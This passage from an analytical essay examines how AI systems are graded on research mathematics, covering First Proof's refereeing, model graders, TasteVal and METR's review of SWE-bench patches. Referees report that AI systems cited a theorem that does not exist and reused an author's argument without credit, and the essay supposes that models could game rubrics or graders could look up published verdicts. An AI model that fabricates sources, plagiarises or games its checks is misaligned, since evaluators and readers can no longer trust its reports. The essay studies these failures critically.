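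FrontierMath led to a dispute about the same question. When OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for its o3 model, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, expected it to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The smaller o3-mini (high) then scored 32% with a Python tool. But a former Olympiad silver medalist who tried the public version found no recent Olympiad problem it could solve. On a monthly Hungarian school contest, the model did about as well as the country's best eighth-grader.

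The discrepancy came partly from the test conditions. OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than the public version could, and the public version scored only 11% in Epoch AI's own test. Glazer read the long reasoning traces and reported that the model used the extra time fairly well to catch its own mistakes.

The type of problem probably mattered too. Epoch AI's later review of the traces found that some correct answers rested on unproved guesses, which would earn few points at an olympiad. But o3-mini's poor contest results were also partly due to wrong answers. One Hungarian problem asks whether a grasshopper can visit every positive whole number exactly once while making a jump of every whole-number length exactly once. It can, but the model consistently gave the wrong answer, so a program that graded only its yes or no would also have failed it.

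### First Proof's first two batches

In *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, February 2026), 11 mathematicians published ten questions from their own research. They had solved every question, with proofs of roughly five pages or less, but had never made the solutions public. They posted encrypted solutions and released the key about a week later. In the meantime, anyone could try the questions with an AI system.

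The experiment was useful but couldn't give a reliable score, because the organizers didn't formally grade the submissions or check how much help people had given the AI. Scientific American reported that several submissions seemed to come from weeklong conversations that mathematicians had checked along the way.

For the second batch, in May and June, the organizers ran every system themselves. Mathematicians in different fields contributed ten new problems, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages that another expert had checked. Each system had 24 hours for all ten problems and no human help. The organizers accepted only publicly available models and harnesses that call them. A harness is software that calls a model many times, for example to plan, criticize and rewrite a proof.

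Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days. Two or three of them read each submission, which was labeled with a random animal name instead of the system's name. An editorial board then used their reports to give each submission one of four verdicts, and it passed with either "essentially flawless" or "minor revisions".

Minor and major revisions were hard to tell apart when a proof contained a gap. The editors asked referees to imagine that a mathematician in the field had fixed the gap, and to call it minor if they would trust the fix without checking it. The rule is practical because it depends on how much more work the proof needs, but referees can still reasonably disagree.

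| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness both relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, the model that OpenAI entered without a harness. UCLA's harness passed five problems, the same number as the model alone, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil passed six. Errors in OpenAI's service left it with no output on another problem, which GPT-5.5 Pro solved on its own and ProofCouncil might otherwise have passed. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gave ProofCouncil's score as six or seven because some answers were close to the pass mark.

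Momus probably did worse than it should have. Its developers reported that technical faults corrupted at least four of its calls to the model. The selection of problems may also have hurt it. Before the test, the contributors tried their problems on several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on which Momus runs, but not GPT-5.5 Pro. None of those models solved any of the ten problems the organizers chose.

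### What the referees found

Submissions often covered routine steps in detail and then passed over the hardest one, sometimes by calling it a standard argument or citing a paper that didn't contain it. In a problem about stretching four-dimensional boxes, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, which contains no such theorem. In another problem, Momus invented a definition and then worked on the wrong question.

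A reader who trusts citations could easily accept such a proof. The referees were specialists, and in Guth's case all three noticed the invented theorem. A grader without specialist knowledge would have to look up each important citation and check that the source contains the result the proof uses.

The referees also caught faults unrelated to correctness. Three systems correctly solved a problem by Richard Schwartz about a variant of the paper Möbius band, a strip with a half twist. They adapted the argument from his recent paper on the original question, and two of them even kept his labels for points without citing the paper. A human author who did this would be accused of plagiarism.

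Even experts often disagree about proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tried to turn the 39 submissions into a test for automatic graders. It discarded the submissions from one system with many errors, then kept only the proofs on which the referees agreed, which left 13 flawed proofs and 3 correct ones. If the discarded system was Momus, the referees had disagreed about 13 of the other 29 proofs. Some of these disagreements may have been only about whether a good proof needed minor revisions, not about whether it should pass.

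### The third batch and negative scores

The third batch, in October 2026, allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages and changed the marking. Thirty experts gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution of earlier work. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the correctness score ranged from −1 to 1. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI for mathematics, a blank response or one acknowledged as partial scored 0, and a submission passed if its average was at least 0.5.

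First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models behind each system:

| System | Main models | Problems passed |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, no harness) | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra cost $36. Humanize, the only system based on a model with downloadable weights, cost about $2,000, and all of its submissions contained major errors.

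MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra but passed three fewer problems than the model did alone. One of its submissions relied on an obsolete definition. Even ProofCouncil, which revises its proofs repeatedly, once replaced a better argument with a worse one. A proof score therefore measures a particular combination of model and harness, and more compute doesn't guarantee a better score.

The negative marks were meant to discourage systems from submitting wrong proofs, which waste the referees' time. With a penalty of one point, submitting a proof raises a system's expected score only when the system is more than 50% sure the proof is correct. Siege declined five problems and passed three of the five it attempted. But the most widely reported result was the number of problems passed, and for that number a blank is no better than a wrong proof, so developers who care mainly about it still have a reason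 to submit everything. Reporting the average correctness score next to the number of passes would give them a reason to decline problems their systems are unsure about.

Negative marks matter because human grading takes a lot of time. If all 30 reviewers worked for both days of the October meeting, they spent 60 working days on at most 45 submissions, or at least 1.3 days on each. At that rate, grading GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions took about 13 days of expert time, although producing them cost only $36. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told Howlett that grading an AI solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task."

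### Separate marks for writing and citation

In the second batch, a correct and comprehensible solution always passed, no matter how badly it was written or referenced. The verdict "minor revisions" could therefore mean either that a proof had a small mathematical gap or that it had copied someone's argument without credit. The third batch used separate marks to distinguish these cases.

The leading systems did better on correctness than on writing or citation. ProofCouncil passed nine problems but received full marks for exposition on only four, and about a third of its responses had a negative average exposition score. First Proof reports that leading models cited earlier work substantially better than before, but only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and 7 of ProofCouncil's had adequate citations.

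Bad exposition makes correctness harder to judge. In the second batch, a referee considered one proof technically almost flawless but found it difficult to check line by line, because its technical arguments were tangled together and had no stated motivation. In another submission, an explanation that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1 interrupted the proof. Both faults make a tired referee more likely to miss an error elsewhere, so asking for clear proofs also makes correctness scores more reliable.

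### How much of the gap remains

In March 2025, a model could score close to 100% on final answers but below 5% on olympiad proofs. A few months later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had systems that wrote proofs at the gold-medal standard, so most of the gap at olympiad level had closed for the leading systems.

For research problems, results on the third batch limit the possible gap between answer and proof scores. GPT-6 Astra's proofs passed on 7 of the 10 problems, so even if it gave the right answer to every problem, its answer score could be at most 30 points higher than its proof score. The maximum gap is 10 points for ProofCouncil, and on the second batch it was 50 points for GPT-5.5 Pro.

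These limits are uncertain because each batch has only ten problems. A system that passes 7 of 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The problems and the marking also changed between June and October, so the rise from five passes to seven isn't a precise measure of progress. It seems clear that, at least for the best systems, high answer scores are less likely to come with low proof scores than they were in early 2025. This may not be true of other models, since Kimi K3, one of the best models with downloadable weights when its developer released it in mid-2026, passed no problems even with a harness.

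### Model graders

A designer with thousands of proofs can't send them all to referees. A model grader can read them much more cheaply, but the designer needs to decide what it should look for and how to combine its verdicts.

Many graders use the olympiad scale from 0 to 7. In *PACE* (2026), which presents an AI agent for proving research conjectures, 7 means a complete and correct solution, and 5 or 6 means that the main result holds but the proof has small, repairable gaps. A score of 3 or 4 is for substantial partial progress with an essential part missing, 1 or 2 is for limited correct observations, and 0 is for nothing that a grader can confirm as relevant. The criteria for each problem are fixed before anyone sees the proofs, so that a grader can't adjust its standards to the first proof it reads. Any valid method can earn full marks, even if it differs from the author's.

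A total on this scale can hide the difference between complete and partial proofs. A model that scores 3 on each of seven problems gets 21 points, the same as one that scores 7 on three problems and 0 on the other four. If the aim is to test whether the model can prove theorems, the designer should also report the number of 7s.

Another approach is to run the same check many times and require agreement. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that writes 128 proofs of a problem and has the same model check each one 64 times. This takes up to 8,192 checks in the first round. The system accepts a proof only if at least 60 of its checks produce a usable verdict and every usable verdict is positive.

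This rule is less strict than it seems. Suppose each check has a 90% chance of missing a particular error, and the checks are independent. The chance that 60 checks all miss it is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. But if the system writes 128 proofs with such errors, there is a 21% chance that at least one passes. The search can continue for eight rounds, and with 1,024 such proofs the chance rises to 84%. In practice, the checks aren't independent, since they come from one model. If the model accepts a false lemma in one check, it may well accept it in all 64.

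A strict rule can also reject good proofs. If each check has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct proof, at least one of 60 independent checks will reject it 45% of the time. A system that can write another proof needs only some extra computing to recover, but a test that grades one submission per problem would reject nearly half of the correct proofs.

The system's developers therefore have a jury of models score the selected proof from 0 to 7, instead of using the system's internal verdicts as its final score. In a second round, the judges can see one another's first assessments, and the lowest score counts. Using separate graders to guide the search and set the score is good practice, because a long search tends to produce proofs with errors that its own grader misses.

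*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compares two ways for a model to grade First Proof solutions. In one, the model reads a whole solution 15 times and votes each time on whether to reject it. In the other, it first proposes specific errors and then votes 15 times on whether each error is substantial. The solution fails if any error gets enough votes.

Proposing specific errors makes a verdict easier for a person to check, since an expert can go directly to the disputed line. However, the method accepts a solution if the model proposes no errors, so its reliability depends on the model noticing the steps that a weak proof skips over. The First Proof referees found most of the problems in such steps.

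### Testing a model grader against experts

A model that writes good proofs isn't necessarily good at finding errors in other proofs. AdvancedMathBench tests the two abilities separately, using errors labeled by experts to test error-finding. *QEDBench* (2026) compares model judges with human experts on proofs that five models wrote in ten university-level subjects, from number theory to differential equations.

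How often a grader agrees with experts can be a misleading measure. Of the 16 proofs in the grading test built from First Proof's second batch, 13 were flawed, so a grader that rejected every proof without reading it would agree with the referees 81% of the time. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* uses a larger set, with 59 invalid and 35 valid solutions, on which the same grader would be right 63% of the time. An evaluator should therefore report the false-accept and false-reject rates separately.

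Small sets can't measure a grader's false-reject and false-accept rates well. If a grader accepts all three correct proofs in the smaller set, its true false-reject rate could still be as high as 63%. If it rejects all 13 flawed proofs, its true false-accept rate could still be as high as 21%. If it rejected all the flawed proofs in a set with 59 of them, that upper limit would fall to 5%.

Graders also need protection from contamination. First Proof publishes its referee reports, so a grader with web access can look up the verdict. The 16-proof test therefore blocked access to GitHub and the First Proof website and included a check of which pages the graders visited.

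Some automatic grading doesn't assess proofs. The developers of the Ansatz harness ran it on the third batch and had a second language model compare the results with the published answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* acknowledges that this compares only the statements, not the proofs. The resulting score isn't comparable to ProofCouncil's 9 or GPT-6 Astra's 7, because the referees rejected submissions for faults that this comparison can't detect.

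### How false accepts inflate a low score

A model grader that accepts some wrong proofs would inflate a weak system's score much more than a strong one's. Suppose such a grader had replaced the referees in First Proof's second batch, and that it accepted every correct proof and 20% of the wrong ones. Momus, which had one passing proof and nine failing ones, would have an expected score of 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8, nearly three times its actual score. ProofCouncil, which had six passing and three failing, would have an expected score of 6.6, only 10% above its actual score.

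The correction for lucky guesses also works for a grader's errors, with an added term for false rejects. If m is the measured share of accepted proofs, a the false-accept rate and r the false-reject rate, the true share is

(m − a) / (1 − a − r).

For Momus, this correctly gives (0.28 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.1, or one problem in ten. But, as with guessing, the result for a low score depends heavily on the estimated rate. An estimate of 25% would give 0.04, and one of 15% would give 0.15.

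The false-accept rate may also differ between models. The 20% might come from a test on proofs with obvious errors, while a newer model may write fluent proofs whose only fault is one invented citation. An evaluator should measure the rate on proofs by the models under test, and again for each new model.

Experts can often save work by reading only the proofs that the grader accepts. If a model solves 5 of 100 problems, and the grader accepts those 5 proofs and 20% of the other 95, experts have 24 proofs to read, about a quarter of the total. They can then remove the false accepts they recognize. They should also read a random sample of the rejected proofs to check whether the grader is rejecting correct ones.

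### When to pay for proof grading

Final answers are usually enough to rank models roughly over many problems, provided the answers are hard to guess. They are much less reliable for judging how far apart the models are. On IMO-Bench, two models that differed by 7 points on final answers differed by 42 points on proofs.

An answer without a proof can also be enough for a single problem if it contains the evidence that it is correct. All four systems in First Proof's second batch, including Momus, solved a topology problem by giving a counterexample. A designer could have asked for the counterexample alone and probably written a program to check it. The problem's author had spent two or three hours trying to prove the opposite, then found a counterexample almost as soon as he looked for one.

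A designer should have proofs graded when a problem asks a yes/no question or has no final answer. Four of the ten problems in the second batch asked for a proof of a given claim. Turning them into final-answer problems would have meant inventing a numerical consequence of each claim, which a solver might find without proving the claim. Grading is also worthwhile when a model solves its first few problems on a very hard test, because a few correct guesses could account for all of them.

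For a large final-answer test, a designer can estimate how much the score overstates a model's reasoning by having experts read a random sample of its correct responses. If a model answers 200 items correctly and experts find valid arguments in 20 of the 30 responses they read, then about 67% of its correct answers have a valid argument, give or take 17 percentage points. At First Proof's pace, reading 30 responses would take about 40 days of expert time, and reading all 200 would take about 270. The model must write out its full argument for every item before the designer draws the sample. Otherwise, it could guess an answer and construct a justification later.

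## What checkable answers leave out of judgment and research

Even when a proof is graded perfectly, somebody had to choose the statement to prove. The questions in First Proof's first batch were lemmas, or intermediate results on the way to a larger theorem, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. The mathematicians who posed them already knew which lemmas their papers needed, so an AI system could assume that each one was worth attempting. Researchers rarely have that assurance, and finding a lemma that makes a theorem manageable can be harder than proving it.

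Mathematicians have also already done part of the work on some open problems. For example, they had reduced the Ramsey bound in HorizonMath to a search for suitable functions.

### Decisions the designer makes for the solver

No checker now in use directly scores the decisions in this table. In most tests, the designer makes these decisions before the solver starts, or the rules remove the need for them.

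| Decision in research | What happens in a checkable test |
|---|---|
| Which question to ask | The designer chooses the question |
| Which concepts to build a theory on | The designer takes them from the literature or from Mathlib |
| Which results matter | Experts rank the problems in advance, or every item counts equally |
| How far to trust uncertain evidence | The answer key or Lean's kernel gives a definite verdict |
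| When to stop | The budget runs out |

Choosing a question is hard partly because it requires already knowing the subject. Cohn argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that people can't just ask mathematicians for the answers they need and skip the explanations, because without understanding they can't work out what they need to know. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of responses to OpenAI's October release, Nicholas Williams points out that mathematicians also have to decide what the good conjectures should be.

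Even an existing list of questions takes judgment to prepare. Some of the problems Paul Erdős left were ambiguous, and Quanta Magazine reports that Thomas Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. A model that receives that version in Lean does not have to do this work.

Theory building is hard to score because definitions are neither true nor false. Someone could define a "prime-genus graph" as a stable graph whose genus is a prime number, and prove a hundred theorems about such graphs. Lean would accept every proof, even if the definition didn't help anyone understand anything. The value of a good definition usually appears later, when other people use it to prove things they care about.

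Scores under a fixed budget also don't show whether a solver knows when to give up. In FrontierMath Erdős, a system that recognizes a dead end after an hour gets the same zero as one that spends the full $300 on it. A mathematician who recognized the dead end could switch to a weaker statement or another problem, and might produce something more useful than a failed attempt.

### What each format leaves out

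Only parts of the research on Hadamard matrices, which are grids of plus and minus signs, can be turned into test items. For a final-answer item, a designer could ask how many there are with 28 rows, treating two as the same if reordering rows and columns or flipping their signs turns one into the other. The answer is 487. With a purpose-built checker, the designer can ask for a matrix of a given size, such as 668 rows. But the main conjecture is that one exists for every multiple of 4, which no single matrix can prove. The designer can state the whole conjecture in Lean, but Lean can't check whether it is the most useful thing to study.

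Math tests that require numerical answers include fewer problems from set theory and logic, and tests that ask for a mathematical object leave out most claims that something is true in every case. Tests that require formal proofs can include those claims, but not in areas such as algebraic geometry, where Lean's library still lacks many definitions.

Checkable answers leave out much of experimental science. CritPt, for example, tests physics through formulas and numbers, so it doesn't cover deciding what to measure in a laboratory. *Q* (2026), a survey of discovery rates by the AI evaluation group METR, notes that physicists, chemists and biologists usually judge one another's work qualitatively. Fields that do have a single number to improve generally get it from problems whose solutions are easy to check.

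Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary* acknowledges such gaps in FrontierMath: Open Problems, the set of unsolved problems with purpose-built checkers. Daniel Litt, one of the editors, expects the benchmark to miss "vast swathes of mathematical activity". Another editor, Dan Romik, says that it covers only a small fraction of mathematical research and favors counterexamples. He explains that it could accept a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis but not a proof. When the proof came in November, Lean could check it.

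Litt also points out that turning an open question into one a program can check involves interesting mathematics. The human proposer does that part, so the test doesn't show whether the model could. Litt warns that some checkers may test something weaker than the original question requires, and that for problems about breaking records, people can tell only afterward whether a solution used a new idea or just more computing. The thin-triangle record in HorizonMath, which GPT-5.4 Pro reached by making small numerical adjustments, looks like a case of more computing.

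Bloom, the third editor, says that solving every problem would show AI had reached or passed the research frontier "for a certain type of question". He would want to know whether the methods were new, solved other problems, and changed how mathematicians understood an area. Answering some of these questions could take decades.

The October proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 shows why checking a proof can't answer Bloom's questions. Leech and colleagues report that the 199-page paper proves a new sieve, a tool for picking out numbers such as primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Four other papers in the release cite it, which is early evidence that it is useful, but Lean would accept the proof even if it were an isolated trick.

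Bloom observed that AI had so far made progress by combining existing ideas, often creatively, and asked whether it could invent techniques of its own. Two of OpenAI's October solutions show how hard it is to tell a new technique from a combination of existing ideas. According to Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Roman Sauer found one of his favorite tricks in both, although the problems had almost nothing in common. He called the solutions deeply creative, but the trick was already in his published work, and it took someone who knew that work to notice.

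### Is AI unusually good at the checkable part?

These gaps would matter less if a system's checkable results reliably indicated its other research abilities. For human mathematicians, such results probably do to some extent, because people who solve hard problems have usually spent years learning what is interesting. An AI system may have acquired its skills very differently. Developers can use a checker to reward successful attempts in training, but they have no comparable program to reward a good choice of question. Epoch AI acknowledges that its format is biased toward constructions, and Bloom suspects that AI may find them especially easy.

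Software security offers some evidence for this worry. METR found that cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. Of those 36, 15 showed signs of AI involvement, and 12 of these had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. Across all software, the number of known vulnerabilities also rose much faster than the number exploited by attackers. AI seems to have increased the supply of confirmed findings more than the supply of important ones, although attackers may not have had time to exploit the most recent vulnerabilities.

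However, being easy to check doesn't guarantee fast progress. METR also looked at seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms, including a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. A program or a stopwatch can judge most of these improvements, but progress had not clearly sped up in any of the seven by August 2026. People had been working on some of them for decades, so they may have already found the easy gains. Companies may also have kept their best improvements secret.

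In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) asked in August whether language models are particularly good at finding mathematical counterexamples, which are often easy to check. He noted that the models can also prove difficult statements. But he doubted that they were better than people at every aspect of mathematics, because models that fast would then have produced far more results. Two months later, OpenAI released 722 papers, which weakens his argument about problem solving but not about theory building.

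djbinder then tested the idea on a much larger number of results. With help from Claude Fable, he ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematics papers mention them, and examined the top 300. Between May and early December 2026, 95 of these were resolved, including 32 of the top 100. Explicit counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people had produced over the previous decade. Disproofs of any kind made up about a third for both. (A disproof doesn't always contain a counterexample, since it may show that one must exist without finding it.)

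Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the October release's 372 results, or 21%, which is almost the same as the figure from djbinder's count. This is only weak confirmation, because many of the results djbinder counted came from the same release. But both figures are evidence against Romik's expectation that, for at least a year, AI breakthroughs would be fairly short and mostly counterexamples or rare objects.

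The samples are too small to rule out a modest difference between AI and people in the share of results that are counterexamples. From 1975 to 2025, people resolved 177 of the top-ranked problems, or about 35 per decade at a steady pace. With 95 AI results and 35 human ones, a gap of 5 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 16 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 21 points lower for AI than for people to 11 points higher. It seems unlikely that AI produces counterexamples far more often than people do.

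A count of solved problems also omits failed attempts. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 false conjectures and 3,000 true ones. If it refutes 10% of the false ones and proves 10% of the true ones, a quarter of its results will be disproofs. If it attempts 2,000 of each and is twice as good at proving as at refuting, a third of its results will be disproofs. The share of disproofs therefore depends both on which problems people choose and on what the model does best. In Proofs and Prompts, Henry Wilton objects that OpenAI hasn't explained how it selected its problems or how often its attempts failed. The total of about 4,000 attempts helps only a little, because it doesn't separate the true conjectures from the false ones.

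Counterexamples and proofs both answer questions that somebody has already posed precisely. djbinder's count is good evidence that AI can do more than search for odd objects. But it doesn't show whether AI is better at answering questions than at choosing them, because every problem on the list already appeared regularly in paper titles and abstracts. The count would not include a new theory or a question nobody had thought to ask.

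The choice of problems also has consequences outside the test. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields medalists, including himself, arguing that AI companies' push to solve problems as a benchmark harms mathematics. Their argument does not depend on the scores being inaccurate.

### Measuring judgment by its results

An evaluator can test some research decisions by letting a model make them and measuring what happens. *TastyBench* distinguishes strategic taste (choosing what to work on) from tactical taste (choosing how to go about it). Tactical taste is easier to measure, because two researchers can work on the same problem and compare results.

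*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does this with eight open-ended tasks in AI research, on subjects such as choosing training data and fine-tuning language models. The model under test only describes experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiments on a single Nvidia H100 AI chip. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total. The score is based on a test set hidden from the model.

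Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same limits, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average. The 95% range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results differed greatly between tasks.

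This measures how well a model chooses its next experiment and learns from the last one. Since the score comes from a working result, the experts who set the baseline don't have to agree on which experiments look promising. A model could also do well with a strategy that no expert would have recommended.

But a single measure of efficiency can hide weak judgment. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers first measured how much a result varied between runs, then ignored any one-off improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress. It also rarely abandoned an idea mid-experiment unless the code had a bug. Its overall efficiency was still about 1.7 times the experts', though the estimate is uncertain enough that it may have been slightly less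 efficient than they were. Cheap, quick experiments may let a model make up for poor handling of evidence in ways it couldn't in a field where each experiment takes a year.

More thinking time seems to help a model decide when to stop. In one variant, Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It then often predicted results numerically in advance and listed conditions for ending an experiment early. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, although the data are consistent with no improvement.

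None of the models produced a new idea by Jaffe and Sherburn's definition, which requires a structural component that doesn't exist in the literature. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 classify 540 final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments, and it found no such component. None of the human submissions met the definition either, and most (72%) combined existing methods, so the result doesn't by itself show that AI lacks originality. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to invent a new component, or the tasks may not require one.

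The tasks are also unusual in that the researcher can get a reliable score for any attempt in a few minutes. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, so the model had to devise its own measure of progress. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts didn't attempt this version, and their efficiency might have fallen as much.

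We would learn more about ordinary research from a version in which experts also have to invent their own measure than from another set of well-defined tasks. That version would still not test strategic taste, the ability to pick problems worth solving, which Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge they don't measure.

### Code that passes its tests

In programming, a checker's results can be compared directly with the judgments of people who would have to use the code. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems in open-source software, and its checker runs tests on the code a model submits. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of such software reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. The changes covered 95 problems from three projects.

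METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68%, so part of their disagreement with the checker comes from variation in expert judgment. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get 50%.

After the adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores. The figures imply that about 58% of the models' changes passed the tests and that the maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The 68% baseline is uncertain by about 13 points either way, but this would only move the gap to between 16 and 30 points.

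Some of the rejected changes had bad style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the program or failed to fix the original problem, so the checker was clearly wrong to accept them. The checker made few false rejects in METR's small sample, where maintainers would have accepted a change that failed the checker for only 1 of 27 problems. False rejects may be more common in other coding tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* warns that tests written for one particular change can reject other valid solutions.

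METR's review measures whether a result is good enough for other people to build on, which is a large part of professional judgment, but not whether the problem was worth fixing. The models had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after comments, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a fundamental limit on what AI can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better.

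An earlier METR comparison covered 18 tasks and one model, with METR's own staff as reviewers. The code changes in that comparison averaged over 500 lines, while the human-written changes in the later sample averaged about 17. Small changes are easier to review, but larger ones involve more choices that tests can't assess, such as how to organize the code. A gap measured on short fixes may therefore be a poor guide to long projects.

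### Judging proposals before anyone does the work

Strategic taste is harder to test, because evaluators can rarely carry out every research proposal to see which was best. They can ask experts instead. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, collected 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked models which proposal in each pair was better. Experienced researchers had discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the test includes only judgments they reported strong confidence in.

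People agree with these verdicts an estimated 77% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the model shared little of the experts' taste. With 92 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points, so it may have shared almost none. Keeping only the confident verdicts makes the answer key more consistent, but it removes the close decisions where judgment matters most. We also don't know whether the experts were right, because nobody compared the results of the proposed projects.

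Another substitute is to see what researchers do next. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals in four areas, the models matched the communities' broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. This is a useful test of whether a model can anticipate a field. However, a community can spend a year on a fashionable mistake, and a model would get credit for predicting it but none for a better idea that nobody else had.

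Rubrics are a third option. An evaluator can list the features of good research, assign points to each, and have experts or a model score a report against them. The TasteVal transcripts suggest some sensible criteria, such as whether the researcher measured random variation before claiming an improvement, and whether they said in advance what result would make them stop. Such criteria capture good practice in handling evidence, which a final score can miss.

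But a rubric can reward only what its author thought of. If developers train on it, a model can learn to include the right paragraph about random variation without letting it affect the conclusion. Scoring decisions instead of descriptions makes the rubric harder to satisfy in this way. For example, the model could be given two results that differ by less than the run-to-run variation, then have to choose whether to repeat the experiment or build on the apparent winner. A program can check this small piece of judgment, although the designer has again chosen the question to consider.

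It isn't clear how far success on such items would carry over to research where nobody can check the outcome. The LessWrong version of *TASTE* treats this as an open question, and suggests that models would probably be much stronger already if gains on one hard-to-check benchmark transferred very well to others. An evaluator could test this by giving the same models TasteVal, a set of expert comparisons and a long research project that specialists review. If the rankings agreed, there would be more reason to use the cheaper tests in place of the long project.

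## What a score allows an evaluator to certify

A score is a count of accepted responses under particular conditions. Any general statement about what an AI system can do goes beyond that count and needs many more details, as Tao (2026) shows in *Mathematics in the age of AI*. His "AI Capability Conjecture" is that *some* AI tools will, at *some* expense and with *some* human supervision, accomplish *some* research-level tasks in *some* fields, with *some* success rate and at *some* level of quality. Two people can disagree about AI in mathematics simply because they specify each "some" differently.

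Evaluators usually want to make one of five claims. Each needs premises that the score itself doesn't contain.

| Claim | What else has to be true | What checkable items supply |
|---|---|---|
| The system solved this problem once | The result is correct, and the system didn't get it from a person or a published solution | Evidence that the result is correct |
| It solves a given share of these problems on a given budget | The evaluator fixed the list and budget in advance and counted every attempt | A count that others can reproduce |
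| It would do as well on similar problems | The items are representative of those problems | Very little, unless the designer sampled the items at random |
| It can't solve such problems | The items are solvable, the checker accepts every right answer, and the system had enough money, suitable tools and no reason to hold back | Failures under the tested conditions |
| It reasons better than people in general | People worked on the same items under the same conditions, and the items cover reasoning in general | Only the system's side of the comparison |

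### From one success to a rate

If you add every pair from n different whole numbers, you can count the primes that divide at least one of the sums. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 have the sums 3, 4 and 5, so the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán proved that the number of primes grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. GPT-6 Astra's strongest proof shows that it grows at least as fast as √n. For a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, this raises the guaranteed number of primes from about 14 to 1,000.

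Since Lean accepted a proof of the right statement, one success certifies that the model can settle this conjecture. Repeated attempts show how reliably it does so. Adamczewski and Bloom report that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all four attempts, for $154 to $249 each, and their first impression is that the four proofs contain three distinct arguments. Finding several arguments for the same result makes it less likely that the model was reciting a solution it had seen. The model also settled a conjecture about coloring networks in all six attempts, for $47 to $271 each.

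Repeated attempts also help in comparing models. In the benchmark run, GPT-6 Astra solved these two conjectures and the other four models solved none. A 2 to 0 result alone is weak evidence that one model is better, because if two equally good models were equally likely to be the one to solve each conjecture, there would be a 50% chance that one of them solved both. The repeats strengthen the evidence because GPT-6 Astra solved the two conjectures in ten attempts out of ten, always for less than $300, so a model that was equally good at them should have solved both.

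### Intervals for small counts

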